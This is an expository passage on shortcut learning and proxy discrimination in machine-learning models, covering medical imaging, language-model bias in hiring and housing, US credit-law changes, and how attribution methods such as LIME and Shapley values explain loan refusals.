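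To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues trained models on five sets of 20,000 patients, with half from each institution. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, but they varied how it was divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
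| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the institution predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on familiar sources and the worse it did on the Indiana data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the models were using the institution to predict pneumonia. A developer who went by the usual test score would have picked the first model in the table, which did worst on the Indiana data.

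The institution was also easy to detect. A separate network identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but covering the token would not have hidden the institution. In a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

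Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups published models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. The groups had taken their positive and negative examples from different sources, so any difference between the sources also separated the positive X-rays from the negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar models on 408 positive X-rays collected from publications and websites, and on negative X-rays from an NIH collection of 112,120. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

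DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. X-rays carry a marker showing which side is left or right, and the marker's style differed between the sources. When they swapped the markers in one pair of X-rays, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive examples, also raised the odds.

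There was some evidence that these models also used the lungs, so it would not have been entirely false to claim that they detect signs of COVID-19 there. But DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. Developers can mislead people by disclosing a feature that a model really uses while omitting the ones that matter more.

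### Larger and newer models

These cases involve fairly small models, and larger ones trained on more varied data might do better. Pathology is a good place to check because developers there now use foundation models, which learn from huge collections of unlabeled tissue images and can then be adapted to many diagnostic tasks. Hospitals differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and these differences are irrelevant to whether a patient has cancer.

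*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that in ten such models, the internal numbers predicted the hospital an image came from more accurately than the type of cancer. This information affected the output, whereas the signal for patients' sex in the X-ray models made little difference. When classifiers built on the pathology models got the cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse the image with others from the same hospital.

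Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 models and found the problem to some degree in all of them. Their "robustness index" measures how much biology, rather than the hospital, determines which images a model treats as similar. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the study. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692), so more data seems to help, but it has not eliminated the shortcut.

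*Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a case from this research in which a model classified clearly malignant tissue as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost exclusively healthy samples.

A shortcut can also be a real medical feature other than the one the developer names. Some models predict from a tissue image whether a tumor has a particular mutation, which could replace a slower and more expensive molecular test. Dawood, Branson and colleagues found in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026) that such models pick up other characteristics that often occur with the mutation. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* (2026), the study covered 8,221 patients with four types of cancer, and performance often depended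 on related mutations or on the tumor's grade, meaning how abnormal its cells look. Since a pathologist can already see the grade, a model that mostly detects grade adds little, even if its predictions are often right.

General-purpose models that handle both images and text also use shortcuts in medical tasks. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the visual concepts that mattered most was "wiring," which meant pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. This equipment shows that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

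In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested language models on deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. They removed all the nouns, so "A man is playing a guitar" became "A is playing a." This should make most questions very hard. Yet on a standard benchmark, every model that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance, regardless of size. If a model scored 90% on the original sentences and guessing gave 33%, it would score 54% to 74% without nouns. On a benchmark designed to be difficult for models, they kept only 14% to 29% of their above-chance performance.

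Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between a model's exposure to the benchmark and how well it performed without nouns, so memorized answers probably don't explain these results. Their best evidence against memorization came from 368 new questions that the models couldn't have seen. A model that relies on the remaining words isn't always taking a shortcut, because a "not" in one of the sentences is often a legitimate reason to suspect a contradiction. The one model that reasoned before answering did not follow the pattern, which suggests that how a model is used may matter more here than its size.

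### Models that judge text

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that further training can favor high-scoring ones. It usually learns from pairs of answers and people's choices between them. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs, mostly because it contained more of what they needed. A reward model that only counted words would agree with people 70% of the time. Its developer might sincerely say that it measures helpfulness, although it would give a higher score to an answer padded with repetition. Headings and bullet points could become shortcuts in the same way. A developer can test for this by changing only the length or format of an answer.

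In Xu and colleagues' experiment, language models preferred versions of résumés that they had written themselves. An employer could have told such a model to consider only skills and experience, and then sincerely stated these as the criteria, but the instruction would describe what the employer wanted rather than how the model chose.

This preference may have a different origin from the shortcuts in X-ray models. An employer that uses a general-purpose language model typically hasn't trained it on hiring decisions, so there may be no hiring data to search for a misleading pattern. Writing like its own may be more predictable to a model trained to predict text, and this may affect the model's judgment of quality. The same preference would be a problem for a company that has a language model grade its own answers alongside those of other models.

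### Does better data solve the problem?

Bad data may be partly to blame in these cases, and better data and tests at several sites might have prevented some of the problems. When Zech and colleagues gave both institutions the same rate of pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as at the institutions it was trained on (0.739). *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) reports a similar result for photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and sound to make images of tissue. A model trained on data in which the device was correlated with disease failed when that correlation changed, but a model trained without the correlation remained stable.

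But the developers had to know that the institution or the device mattered before they could balance the data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that more data of the same kind does not necessarily help, although less biased data can. Choosing data carefully can also fail. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts, but models trained on it still did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

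A model trained on data from a single hospital could also learn a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The departments used different manufacturers' machines and had different rates of pneumonia (41.1% and 32.8%), so a model could use the type of machine to help predict pneumonia.

Testing a model at other hospitals reveals shortcuts that work only at the original one, but some shortcuts work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for models meant to detect the condition. Because the treatment is common, a model that detects drains could do well in tests at every hospital. It would then miss the patients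 who need it most, whose collapsed lung nobody has found or treated yet. DeGrave and colleagues likewise warn that a model may do well at a new hospital because its shortcuts also work there.

Other methods are meant to stop a model from using a shortcut. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes additional training that teaches pathology models to disregard differences in stain and scanner. This training raised the robustness index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores leveling off at around 0.9. Kömen and colleagues tried standardizing image colors and correcting the models' internal numbers for differences between hospitals. These corrections considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. All of these methods target differences that pathologists already knew about.

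Another approach is to train the model to do well on the group for which it makes the most errors, instead of on average. In the drain example, that group might be patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. As *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) points out, this requires labels showing which examples each shortcut affects, so someone has to identify the shortcut first.

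Some methods need less prior knowledge. A developer can collect data at several hospitals and penalize the model for using features whose relationship with the disease varies between hospitals. The developer needs a record of where each image came from, but doesn't need to know which visual detail identifies the hospital. This method can't remove a shortcut such as the drain if that shortcut has the same relationship with the disease at every hospital.

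Researchers can also find a shortcut they didn't suspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the airplane padding with software that groups a model's decisions by which parts of the image contributed most. They had already examined these contributions by hand for all 20 categories and missed the padding. The software showed them that the network treated some airplane images differently from others, but they still had to recognize the padding as the reason and change it to confirm that the network relied on it.

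## Does leaving a variable out mean the model does not use it?

Some shortcuts let a model recover information that the developer removed on purpose. To avoid discrimination, a lender may delete race, sex and age from its data and then tell applicants, "Our model does not consider race, sex or age." This is true if "consider" means "receive as an input," and anyone with the list of inputs can confirm it. But most applicants would take it to mean that their race makes no difference to their score, which is a claim about reliance. Researchers call the lender's approach blindness, and few favor it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) explains that a model can effectively recreate a hidden attribute from the other inputs.

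### How other inputs replace a missing one

Suppose a lender's past customers belong to two groups of equal size, and 60% of group A repaid their loans, compared with 40% of group B. The lender deletes group membership from its records and trains a model on postcode alone. There are two postcodes. The first contains 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and the second contains everyone else. Within each group, the repayment rate is the same in both postcodes.

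The repayment rate in the first postcode is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and in the second it is 0.42. A model that fits the data will score everyone at their postcode's repayment rate. Group A's average score is then 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.564, and group B's is 0.436. The gap between the groups is 0.2 in the data and 0.128 in the scores, so 64% of it remains. In general, if the postcode matches the group with probability p, the share that remains is (2p − 1)², which is 16% when p is 0.7 and zero when p is 0.5.

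Turning scores into decisions can make the gap much larger. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it approves everyone in the first postcode and nobody in the second. It therefore approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The approval rates differ by 80 percentage points, while the repayment rates differ by 20.

Several weak predictors of the group can together be almost as accurate as one strong predictor. Suppose three inputs each match the group 80% of the time and are otherwise unrelated. A model that follows the majority of the three will match the group 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, almost as often as the postcode does. Inputs that don't predict the group individually can also predict it in combination. Suppose half of each group rents and half owns a car, but all the renters in group A own cars and none of the renters in group B do. A developer who checks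 each input separately for correlation with race would find nothing, but the two together predict the group perfectly.

### Race in medical images

A developer can at least search a table of inputs for combinations like these, but there may be nobody who can identify the proxy in an image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, although radiologists generally believe they can't see race in a scan. The models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

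Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Cropping a chest X-ray to one-ninth of the image usually left it almost as informative about race.

These models learned race because the researchers trained them to predict it. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), included a model trained only to detect disease. The researchers kept its learned features fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race from them, which reached an AUC of 0.86. Some other kinds of scan reveal less about race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted race from heart ultrasounds less accurately than age or sex, apparently through known differences between the patient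 populations.

A diagnostic model that encodes information about race may still not use it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of models and measured how well each model's features predicted patients' demographics and how much its error rates differed between groups. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in their error rates, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in one task and 0.71 for race in another. Yang and colleagues concluded that the models use demographic shortcuts. However, a correlation across models is weaker evidence than an intervention, because some other difference in training could have increased both the demographic encoding and the error gaps.

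More recent models still encode race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model encoded far more about race than radiologists could detect, and that its diagnoses were less even across groups than the radiologists' were. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) found demographic signals even when comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. However, in one large collection of X-rays, only about a third of its detection methods on average agreed on race, excluding methods that always raise an alarm.

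Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that removing the linear signal for sex from X-ray models had little effect, also tested race. The models encoded race well (0.83), but removing its linear signal lowered their scores for medical findings by only 0.0015 on average. The models also performed unevenly across racial groups, and removing the signal barely changed this gap, from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues think the gap reflects differences in how common the findings are and how they appear in each group. A model can therefore perform worse for one group while making little use of race, at least of the linear signal this method removes.

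These results do not necessarily contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who trained whole networks for each diagnosis. Kim and colleagues instead added simple classifiers to fixed networks. As with sex, a more flexible classifier could still recover race afterward (AUC 0.91).

Some medical models seem to use few features that also predict race. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* compared the features that one model used to identify the site of a cancer from written reports with those that another used to predict race. The two sets barely overlapped, and deleting the shared features changed accuracy for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points.

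### Dialect and wording

Text can reveal a person's background even when it mentions no personal details. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, some of them matched in meaning. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up." The models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose to convict for 68.7% of the African American English texts and 62.1% of the standard ones. The same models gave much more favorable answers when asked directly about African Americans. A developer who tested only for the effect of stating a person's race could have missed this bias.

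Those experiments used GPT-4 and older models, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persists in some later ones. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated matched tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The African American English versions got worse ratings, and the difference grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants. The researchers also trained the Llama model to give both versions the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but did not consistently do so in side-by-side comparisons.

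The effect isn't limited to American dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models on judgments about tenants, neighbors and roommates. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than the American standard for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal, so the models weren't simply penalizing every unfamiliar variety. The study measured the probabilities that models assign to words, not decisions about housing. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

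Deleting names from résumés would also leave some clues to gender in place. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five language models, each in two recruiter roles, estimated a salary for every version. The average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

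Keita and colleagues then varied the identity details and the descriptions separately on 300 résumés, using four of the models. Stereotypically male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. In those four, the identity details accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap, so an employer who removed them would leave the rest in place. But the researchers chose the descriptions to fit stereotypes, so the size of the effect on real résumés depends on how differently men and women describe themselves.

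### When the target is a proxy

The outcome that a model learns to predict can also be a proxy. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software did not receive patients' race. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted patients' future medical costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

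Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has trouble getting appointments and so costs $6,000 a year instead of $10,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank that patient as less in need. Checking the inputs for proxies might not reveal the problem, since every input could be a proper medical fact. The developer's statement that the model "identifies patients with the greatest needs" would still be false, because the developer trained the model to predict cost, not need.

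Developers often have to use a substitute of this kind. Tschantz gives the example of a parole board that wants to know who will commit another crime. Its records show only who was convicted again, so they leave out offenders who were never caught and include people convicted by mistake. If the police watch one neighborhood more closely, a model trained on these records may give people who live there higher risk scores even if they offend no more than anyone else.

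### Proxy or legitimate factor?

Income is correlated with race in the United States, but few people would say a lender that considers income is secretly considering race. A definition of proxy use therefore needs more than correlation. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) requires that some step in the model's computation be strongly associated with the protected attribute, and that changing the result of that step can change the output.

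Datta and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses zip codes to decide on loans. If it approves applicants from the mostly white zip codes and refuses those from the mostly Black ones, the rule is associated with race and affects the decision, so it counts as proxy use. If it approves one white and one Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburbs, the zip code still affects the decision, but the rule has no association with race, so this is not proxy use. In a third version, the bank keeps the first rule but also approves people who show little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Approvals are then no longer associated with race, but the program still contains a step that sorts people by race and acts on the result. An audit of approval rates would miss that step, so a tester has to examine the program itself, which is practical for the simple models Datta and colleagues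 analyzed but much harder for a large neural network.

The definition also comes in degrees. The strength of the association between a step's result X and a protected attribute Z is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. A perfect proxy scores 1 and an unrelated variable scores 0. In the lender's case, where the postcode matches the group 90% of the time, the strength is 1 − (0.469 + 0.469) / 1.469 = 0.36. A developer who investigated only associations above 0.5 would find no proxy use, even though approval rates differ by 80 points.

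Whether a proxy use is acceptable is a separate question, which Datta and colleagues leave to human judgment. The lender's model shows why they have to. Compare the original data with an alternative in which people in the second postcode repay less often whatever their group, perhaps because the main local employer has closed:

| Repayment rate | First postcode | Second postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, group A | 60% | 60% |
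| Original data, group B | 40% | 40% |
| Alternative data, either group | 58% | 42% |

Both sets of data produce the same model, with scores of 0.58 and 0.42. In the original data, the postcode predicts repayment only because it indicates the group. In the alternative, it predicts repayment equally well within each group, and knowing the group does not improve the prediction. Since the model is the same, no test of it alone can show whether the postcode is a stand-in for the group or matters in its own right.

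Both cases involve the same degree of proxy use under Datta and colleagues' definition. Tschantz describes a narrower definition, from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, under which proxy discrimination occurs only if the model uses an input because of its association with the protected attribute. This definition would cover the original data but not the alternative. To apply it, the lender would have to check whether the postcode still predicts repayment among people of the same group. A lender that has deleted the group data can't do this, and US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race for loans other than mortgages. Without that data, it is harder for the lender to find out whether its statement about race is misleading.

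Defenders of using correlated factors argue that lenders have an obvious reason to consider income, and that banning every factor correlated with race would leave them almost nothing to consider. Datta and colleagues similarly argue that, given enough inputs to a machine learning model, some combination will predict almost any protected attribute. They therefore count a step in the model's computation as a proxy only if the step predicts the attribute and the attribute predicts the step.

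Critics reply that a rejected applicant is no better off because the factor sounds legitimate, and that companies often assume a factor is relevant without checking. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971, an employer required a high-school diploma for jobs where, as Datta and colleagues note, it had little to do with competence, and the requirement excluded many Black workers. A check within each group would help expose such cases. But it can't settle what to do about a factor that predicts repayment and also passes on the effects of past discrimination, such as income lowered by unequal pay. That is a policy choice, and people who agree on all the facts about the model can still disagree about it.

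In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to separate these routes in résumé screening. They generated about 60,000 résumés from US population statistics and estimated how much of the effect of gender or race on a model's score passed through qualifications (education and years of experience) and how much through proxies (name and address). In 53 of 120 tests, both routes affected the score. In six others, direct and indirect effects nearly canceled out, so comparing average scores would have shown no problem.

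In 49 of the 80 tests where the résumé did not state race or gender and had no photograph, Yu and colleagues also found an effect that neither route explained. They attribute this to models inferring the missing attribute. The models saw only the résumé, so the effect must have come through something in it. Some of the effect may be due to the study's grouping of detailed information into broad categories. The researchers also acknowledge that others might sort the factors differently. For example, an address could be a legitimate factor for a job that requires a short commute.

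### Proxies in credit and employment law

Until 2026, US credit regulations dealt with unintended proxies through the "effects test," under which a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it disadvantaged a protected group much more than others, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal practice could reasonably do so. If the two groups were racial groups, the lender with the postcode model would have had to justify the 80-point gap in approvals, regardless of why the model had learned to use postcodes.

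The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this test from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the new commentary, which allows neutral criteria unless they stand in for a protected characteristic and someone chose or used them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. This wording fits a manager who picks postcodes to exclude a group, but it fits a trained model poorly, since the model may have learned the pattern without anyone intending or noticing it. The wording does not make clear whether a lender that discovers the proxy and keeps it because it improves accuracy has acted with that intention. It also gives lenders less reason to look for proxies.

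The Bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never authorized the effects test. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies that Congress modeled the act on *Griggs* and that regulators and courts accepted the test for 50 years. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, and courts need not accept the Bureau's reading of the act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns lenders that they may still be liable for unintended effects under state lending laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

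Federal employment law also still allows claims based on unequal effects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley is suing a company whose software many employers use to screen applications. He alleges discrimination against older, minority and disabled applicants, according to the Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026). In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the claims about unequal effects to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

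The first ruling matters for developers because a company that supplies a screening model, not just the employer that uses it, may be held liable for the results. But both rulings decided only whether and how the case could proceed, not whether Workday's software discriminates or infers age from details such as graduation dates. The court may never need to decide whether the software infers age, because applicants can win a claim about unequal effects without proving which learned features caused them.

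## Can attribution methods identify the real reasons for a prediction?

A lender that refuses a loan has to state its principal reasons. If it uses a neural network, it usually looks for them with an attribution method, which divides responsibility for the score among the inputs.

Attribution methods can give accurate, repeatable answers to a precisely stated question about a model's inputs. But someone has to choose the question, and different reasonable choices can produce different main reasons for refusing the same application. The answers also describe input variables, such as "debts" or "résumé text," rather than the patterns the model learned to detect in them.

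### How the main methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't need access to the model's internals. To explain one refusal, it makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of −2 for debts means that, for applications similar to this one, the score falls by about 2 for each extra unit of debt.

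LIME's result depends on how much the altered copies differ from the original input. Suppose a model refuses everyone whose debts exceed 50% of their income, and an applicant's debts are at 60%. If the copies have debts between 55% and 65%, the model refuses all of them, and LIME gives debts no weight. If the copies range from 40% to 80%, LIME gives debts a large weight. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) warns that such methods fail when the refused applicant is far from the approved one and a straight line fits the model poorly in between.

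Gradient methods use the slope of the model's output, which is how fast the score changes as an input increases slightly. For an image classifier, the slopes for all the pixels form a map of where small changes matter most. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one, then multiplies each input's average slope by the total change in that input. Gradient methods suit neural networks but not decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and is flat between them.

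Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the score of some reference, such as an approved applicant. The method starts with the reference's values, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each switch. The change can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages over every possible order. The contribution of input k is

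φₖ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs without k, including the empty set. The model's score is v(S) when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The second bracket is the change in score from switching k to the applicant's value after the inputs in S have been switched. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before k.

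For example, suppose the score is x₁ × x₂, the applicant has (2, 3), and the reference has (1, 1). Switching x₁ first raises the score from 1 to 2, and switching it second raises the score from 3 to 6. The contribution of x₁ is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. The contribution of x₂ is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. The contributions add up to 5, the difference between the applicant's score of 6 and the reference's score of 1.

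The best-known version, SHAP, defines v(S) as the model's average output given the applicant's values for the inputs in S. Baseline Shapley, which Nair and colleagues adapted for lending, uses a single reference person instead of an average. For n inputs, an exact calculation takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, or 1,024 for ten inputs and about a million for twenty. With more inputs, software usually has to estimate the Shapley values.

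### From contributions to reasons for refusal

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo showed how a bank could turn these values into reasons. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten inputs each and trained a neural network to predict default. The bank in their example refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 25%. As the reference, they used a profile with each input at its 75th percentile, after recoding credit age. The model gave this profile a 1.6% probability of default.

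One refused applicant had a predicted default probability of 29.4%. The applicant's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default) differed from the reference's by 3.24, and the method divides this difference among the inputs. Credit age contributed 1.93 and the number of credit inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01. The number of credit card inquiries in the past two years added only 0.19, although the applicant differed from the reference more on this input. Nair and colleagues suspected that this might be an artifact, because the two inquiry counts are highly correlated.

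They therefore grouped related inputs into five factors and switched each factor's inputs together. The table gives each factor's share of the difference for this applicant and for another whose predicted probability of default was 85.8%.

| Factor | Applicant at 29.4% | Applicant at 85.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Late payments | 0% | 75.7% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
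| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Credit utilization | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The bank can rank the factors by size and report the largest. It would give the applicant at 29.4% two reasons, a short credit history and too many inquiries. For the other applicant, late payments come first and credit age second. If the three measures of late payment had not been grouped, credit age would have ranked third. So the way inputs are grouped can affect the order of the reasons.

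### Compared with whom?

As with a scorecard, the main reason can depend on the reference used for comparison, even for a very simple model. Suppose a score is x₁ + x₂, and a refused applicant has the values (2, 3). Because the score is a sum, each feature's contribution is the applicant's value minus the reference's value.

| Reference | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
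| Average of all applicants (5, 4) | −3 | −1 | x₁ |
| Average of approved applicants (5, 8) | −3 | −5 | x₂ |

Both calculations are correct. Comparing the person with all applicants explains why they scored below the typical applicant, and comparing them with approved applicants explains why they scored below the people who got loans. A lender that reports x₁ or x₂ as "the main reason" without naming the comparison has left out the information that determines which feature is the main reason.

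*AI FAQS*, from FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, likewise warns that the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of method. US regulators have not settled these choices. *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, notes that the example methods in Regulation B's commentary date from 1982 and may be hard to apply to current models.

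Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of reference applicants changes the main reason for a refusal. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on simulated credit records and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then compared each of 2,000 refused applicants with 50 who had barely passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant. Switching from random to similar references changed the main reason for 32% of the refused applicants.

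One of these applicants had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53% of their available revolving credit (such as credit cards). A positive number in the table means that the factor raised the applicant's estimated risk above that of the references.

| Factor | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
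| Other factors | −0.44 | +0.01 |

The random references also used 53% of their credit on average, so revolving credit couldn't explain why they passed and the applicant didn't. The similar references all had late payments too but used only 27% of their credit, so revolving credit became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large, but the 32% figure covers all 2,000.

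Auditors of hiring software also have to choose a reference. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the group with the highest selection rate, to test whether the decision would change if the candidate belonged to that group. It avoids using the average candidate because the audit would then measure how a person differs from the average.

### Disagreement between methods

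Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model's score depends only on credit utilization, the share of available credit that a person uses. The score is 1 at 10% utilization, rises steadily to 4 at 20%, and then falls steadily, reaching 3 at 30%. For an applicant at 30%, the gradient is negative because slightly higher utilization would lower the score. But the applicant scores 2 points higher than a reference at 10%, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give utilization a contribution of +2. A reader could conclude from the gradient that utilization counts against the applicant and from the other two methods that it helps, although all three results describe the model correctly.

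Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that attribution methods often give conflicting explanations in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to the denial of a loan and another in which it counted against the denial.

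Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods, using data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They checked whether each pair of methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order, and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the output. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. Disagreement tended to be greater for the loan data, which had 20 inputs.

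When each method ranked the 11 most important words in a news article, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of these words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked large patches or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 for pixels.

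Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead methods to produce "differently false explanations." That may be part of the problem, but the utilization example shows that two correct explanations can also disagree. Comparing the outputs doesn't reveal which has happened. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

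*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make a model easier to work with, but two methods that agree may still both measure something other than the real reasons for a prediction. Developers could also deliberately deceive people by making explanations look acceptable when the model is not.

### Which explanation is faithful?

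An obvious way to settle a disagreement is to test which explanation is more faithful, meaning which one more accurately represents the model. Unfortunately, the tests disagree too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this to three choices that every such test involves:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the tester runs through the model, for example copies without the features that the explanation named.
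- **Assessment:** which response counts in the explanation's favor, such as a large drop in the score.
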